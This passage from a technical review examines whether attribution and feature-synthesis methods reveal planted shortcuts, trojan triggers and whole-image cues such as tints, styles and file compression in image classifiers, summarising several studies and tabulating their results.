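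CS has a similar problem with any large cue. A random heatmap scores 0.10 on average, whatever the cue's size, but if a blur covers 80% of the picture, the best possible score is only 0.125. If a tint covers the whole picture, every heatmap scores 0.10. CS therefore can't show whether the good results for SHAP and Attri-Net extend to whole-image cues.

Choosing only images whose prediction changes also causes problems at 0% and 100%. At 0%, the training images contain no cue, and Sun and colleagues expect a CS of 0. But if adding the tag changes the prediction, the tag matters for that image, and a correct heatmap should highlight it. At 100%, some results are missing because no prediction changed, even though the networks had almost perfect scores. Those scores depend only on how a network ranks the images, so a network could rank the marked X-rays highest and still put every image on the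 same side of its decision threshold.

Attri-Net's success with the lines is still evidence that a map can reveal an intensity change, although the lines have sharp edges. An engineer can't use Attri-Net to inspect an existing ResNet. She would have to train a new classifier, which might rely on different features. In the example images, SHAP tended to highlight only the cue, while Attri-Net also highlighted signs of an enlarged heart.

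A follow-up, *Attri-Net* (2024), planted the text "CXR-ROOM1" in X-rays with enlarged hearts. The text was legible in the model's overall explanation for that condition, so an engineer could have read it without knowing to look for it. A uniform change in brightness could not be identified this way because it contains no text. The planted text also appeared faintly in the explanation for edema, which often accompanies an enlarged heart.

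### Removing a color from digits

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, used explanations to correct networks during training. They add a penalty for wrong explanations to the usual penalty for wrong predictions:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(X), y\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}\big(\mathrm{expl}_\theta(X), \mathrm{expl}_X\big).$$

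Here $\mathrm{expl}_\theta(X)$ is the explanation of the network's output, $\mathrm{expl}_X$ is the explanation the user wants, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. To stop a network from using a tag, the user sets the desired attribution of the tag's pixels to zero. This tests the explanation method indirectly, because the penalty can't remove a cue if the method doesn't detect that the network uses it.

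They used two versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In DecoyMNIST, a gray patch in a random corner indicates the digit. In ColorMNIST, each digit has its own color in training, and the test set inverts the colors. The test accuracies, averaged over 30 runs, were:

| Planted cue | No penalty | Squared gradients | Expected gradients | CDEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch | 60.1% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
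| Digit color | 0.2% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 31.0% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy, so the unpenalized network's 0.2% means it relied almost entirely on color. All three penalties corrected the network's reliance on the patch. The penalty on squared gradients didn't reduce its reliance on color, and the penalty on expected gradients reached 10% accuracy only when it made the network give every image the same answer. Penalizing differences between the attributions of the three color channels didn't help either.

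The patch has its own pixels, so the user can train the network to ignore them. A digit's color and shape occupy the same pixels, so lowering the attribution there discourages the use of both. CDEP, the paper's new method, scores groups of pixels and includes the interactions between them. Rieger and colleagues reasoned that a single pixel can show color but not shape, so they penalized only the contributions of single pixels.

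This was the only penalty to beat guessing, but its 31% is far below the 97% that CDEP reached with the patch. It also required the researchers to know that color was the problem. They call the task a toy example because anyone who knew that could convert the images to grayscale.

Another of their experiments shows that gradient penalties can fail on localized cues too. About half the benign images in a skin cancer collection contain colorful patches, but none of the cancerous images do. Penalizing gradients reduced the network's AUC on images without patches from 0.87 to 0.75, while CDEP raised it to 0.89. Memory limits forced the researchers to use small batches and try few settings for the gradient penalty, so this comparison is weaker than the one on digits.

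These experiments start with a known cue and try to remove it. *H-Sets* (2026) uses DecoyMNIST to test whether an attribution method can find the cue, and reports that the method's heatmap highlights the corner patch rather than the digit. This is a useful check for false reassurance, but the patch is easier to find than a digit's color.

### A patch, a fork or the texture of jellybeans

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) compared localized and whole-image cues in one network. They planted 12 "trojans" in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Each trojan is a trigger that makes the network predict a particular wrong class. Four triggers were small pictures pasted onto the image, such as a smiley. Four were styles, such as jaguar fur or wood grain, which an algorithm applied to the entire image. The last four were objects already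 in the photographs, such as forks.

Only about 1 in 3,000 training images had a given patch or style. These cues are much rarer than the planted tags in the radiographs, and an ordinary test set doesn't contain them. The network still learned them. The published success rates average 95% for patches, 94% for styles and 37% for natural objects. Weaker reliance on the styles therefore doesn't explain why a method would find the patches but miss the styles.

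The researchers tested 16 attribution methods, but only on patches. They measured the correlation between each heatmap and a mask that is 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. For a style, the mask would be 1 everywhere, and correlation with a constant is undefined, so this test can't show whether attribution methods reveal styles.

Even on patches, the only method that consistently beat an edge detector that ignores the network was occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time. The input gradient, LIME and three other perturbation methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average. Casper and colleagues conclude that attribution methods struggle to highlight the triggers. In a later revision of *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) describe the same results more favorably, as showing that most methods roughly located the trigger. Both descriptions can be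 right, because an edge detector can also roughly locate a conspicuous patch.

Casper and colleagues tested nine feature-synthesis methods on all three kinds of trigger. These methods construct images or patches that push the network toward a chosen class, without needing any images that contain the trigger. The researchers showed the results to 1,000 people, 100 for each method and 100 for all nine combined, and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options.

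No single method helped people pick the right trigger more than half the time, and none was generally successful with styles. Several methods construct only a small patch, which may be a poor way to show a style. But one of the best methods overall produces a full image, and it wasn't generally successful with styles either. For styles, the researchers also let TABOR, a trigger-reconstruction method, change the whole image, but it performed badly on the benchmark in general.

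This is good evidence that whole-image cues can be hard to reveal even without a heatmap. It doesn't apply directly to tints, because a style changes color, texture and contours together. Participants also have to recognize what jaguar fur would look like spread over an unrelated photograph. A plain tint might be easier to recognize, or too faint to notice.

### Comparing a network with sound ones

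Denain and Steinhardt tested whether explanations differ between sound and altered networks. They trained 12 ordinary ResNet-50s on ImageNet from different random seeds and compared 24 altered networks with them. For a single image, the altered network's anomaly score is

$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{12}\sum_{i} d(z, z_i)}{\frac{1}{66}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)},$$

where $z$ is the altered network's explanation, $z_1$ to $z_{12}$ are the ordinary networks' explanations, and $d$ measures how different two images look. A score above 1 means that the altered network's explanation is farther from the ordinary ones than those are from each other. This supplies the comparison between sound networks that Adebayo and colleagues' scores lack.

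They averaged the score over 50 images and counted a network as detected if its average was higher than that of every ordinary network. The table gives the number of networks that each method detected:

| Change in training | Networks | Guided Backpropagation | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class number in a corner | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Backdoor, triggered by altered pixels | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
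| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noise on every image | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Artistic styles | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These results don't show that noise and styles are easier to detect than a corner number, because the noise and styles didn't indicate the class and so weren't shortcuts. The networks' accuracy on ordinary images also fell to 40% or less with noise and to 60% with styles, so an engineer could probably notice a problem without a heatmap.

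The noise result strengthens the doubt about the EDS scores for noise, because all the methods distinguished noise-trained networks from ordinary ones even though the noise predicted nothing. However, Cardozo and colleagues may have used milder noise.

The researchers blurred faces throughout the training set, so the blur wasn't a planted shortcut either. It mainly affected a few classes, such as harmonica. Most of the 50 test images probably had little to do with the change, so averaging over them could have hidden its effect.

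A second test checked whether the anomaly score is higher on images where the altered network should behave differently. Results are given as AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The four attribution methods, including a combination of Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM, scored at least 0.94 for backdoors and between 0.76 and 0.87 for blurred faces. For the corner number, Grad-CAM scored only 0.53 to 0.55. Integrated Gradients scored 0.77 to 0.85 when up to half the training images had the number, but 0.42 when all of them did.

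That drop surprised Denain and Steinhardt. It may have happened because a network trained only on numbered images also behaves abnormally on the supposedly ordinary images, which have no number. A network trained with numbers on a tenth of its images may barely use them, so a low score for it could be correct.

#### Scoring the real evidence instead

*Hide and Seek* (2026) uses another approach that doesn't need the cue's location. As a network relies more on an added shortcut, it should rely less on real concepts, so a good method's scores for those concepts should fall along with the network's accuracy on clean images.

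TCAV didn't show this pattern. Its correlations were 0.27 on celebrity photographs and −0.42 on everyday scenes, neither statistically significant. The reported p-values correspond to about 11 data points for each collection, so the tests could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Because TCAV ignores the size of a network's response, its scores may also stay high while reliance on a concept shrinks.

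### Brightness and file compression

Most heatmap methods failed on the lightness cue that Clark and colleagues planted, but clustering exposed the radiographs that Pahde and colleagues had brightened.

Compression accidentally created a shortcut for a detector of AI-generated product photographs. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, collected 169,751 real photographs in WebP format and 16,776 generated ones in JPEG. On held-out images, their best network's area under the precision–recall curve was 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. When they converted the generated test images to WebP, this score fell to 0.7254. The same conversion changed the scores of five public detectors by at most 0.07, so it hadn't destroyed the evidence that the images were generated.

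The researchers first tried to repair the detector by converting the generated training images to WebP and retraining it. The real photographs didn't get this extra conversion, so the repair in effect planted a new whole-image cue, the trace of the conversion. The repaired detector scored 0.9976 on converted images but caught only 24.7% of generated images in their original format. Giving both classes the same final conversion worked much better, raising the score on the original files by 0.176 on average across two versions of the detector.

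The researchers found the problem by changing the compression and measuring the output, without using heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues use a similar method when they add a tag and count the switches.

Heatmaps were tested on the detectors by deleting the highlighted region and checking whether the score fell more than it did after deleting a random region. For the detector with the faulty repair, no heatmap did better than random deletion. For the final detector, 12 of 17 heatmaps did better than random on locally edited photographs, but only 8 did on fully generated images.

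Kuturin and colleagues attribute the failure on the first detector to its lack of response, since it called 96 of 100 edited photographs real. A diffuse cue would produce the same result. If every region carries an equal share of the evidence, deleting any tenth of the picture has the same effect, so even a correct heatmap can't beat a random one. The deletion test is therefore as uninformative about a uniform cue as Attr% is.

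### Vision transformers

The compression study used a transformer, but it tested whether maps identified influential regions, not whether they revealed the compression. Other tests on transformers look for cues outside the labeled object. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* lists color aberrations among the signals a model may exploit. Its method removes each of the 196 patches, or tokens, in turn and records the drop in the model's confidence.

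A transformer can process an image with a patch missing, so the method doesn't have to paint over the gap. This avoids LIME's problem of filling a hidden patch with its own tinted color, but the other 195 patches still carry the tint. Suppose that a model's output is the average redness of the patches it receives. Removing patch $k$ then lowers the output by

$$\bar{r} - \bar{r}_{-k} = \frac{r_k - \bar{r}}{195},$$

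where $r_k$ is the redness of the patch, $\bar{r}$ is the average over all 196 patches, and $\bar{r}_{-k}$ is the average without patch $k$. A tint adds the same amount to $r_k$ and $\bar{r}$ and therefore cancels. The map is identical with and without the tint, even if the tint changes the model's prediction.

The test then divides the average influence of patches outside the object's bounding box by the average inside it. A ratio above 1 indicates a spurious cue. In the photograph from the earlier tint example, an object with a redness of 0.8 covers a fifth of the image and the rest has a redness of 0.2. If the box fits the object exactly, the ratio is −0.25 with or without the tint, so the test does not detect the tint. A real transformer may respond to a tint differently, because its patches interact before it makes a prediction.

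*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) includes a planted-shortcut test that looks for the cue by tracing errors back to training images. The experimenters taught a network to associate a small patch with dogs, then added the patch to pictures of ships. They mapped which pixels linked the misclassified ships to the most harmful training images. As the patch became more common in training, a larger share of the strongest influence fell inside it. The paper also compares example maps for a vision transformer and two ResNets, but those images don't contain the patch.

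### The results by cue

| Study and cue | Extent | Method | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, hospital tag | Localized | SHAP | CS | Excellent detection |
| Sun and colleagues, bright lines | Long, narrow regions | SHAP and Attri-Net | CS and example maps | SHAP struggled; only Attri-Net's maps were readable |
| Sun and colleagues, slanting occlusion | Lower part of the image | SHAP and Attri-Net | Example maps | The most intuitive maps of the six methods |
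| *Attri-Net*, text tag | Localized | Built-in overall explanation | Visual inspection | Text legible |
| Rieger and colleagues, corner patch | Localized | Three explanation penalties | Test accuracy | 97% to 99%, against 60% without a penalty |
| Rieger and colleagues, digit color | The digit's own pixels | Three explanation penalties | Test accuracy | 31% for CDEP; the others no better than guessing |
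| Casper and colleagues, pasted pictures | Localized | 16 attribution methods | Correlation with the patch | Only occlusion consistently beat an edge detector |
| Casper and colleagues, styles | Whole image | Nine synthesis methods | Choices by human participants | None generally successful |
| Denain and Steinhardt, corner number | Localized | Integrated Gradients; Grad-CAM | Networks detected | Four of four; one of four |
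| Clark and colleagues, lightness | Whole image | Five attribution methods | Share on the lightness channel | Four mostly followed image brightness |
| Kuturin and colleagues, compression (accidental) | Whole image | Converting the files | Precision–recall area | Fell from 0.9999 to 0.7254, exposing the shortcut |
| *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, small patch | Localized | Maps of training influence | Strongest influence inside the patch | Rose as the patch became more common |
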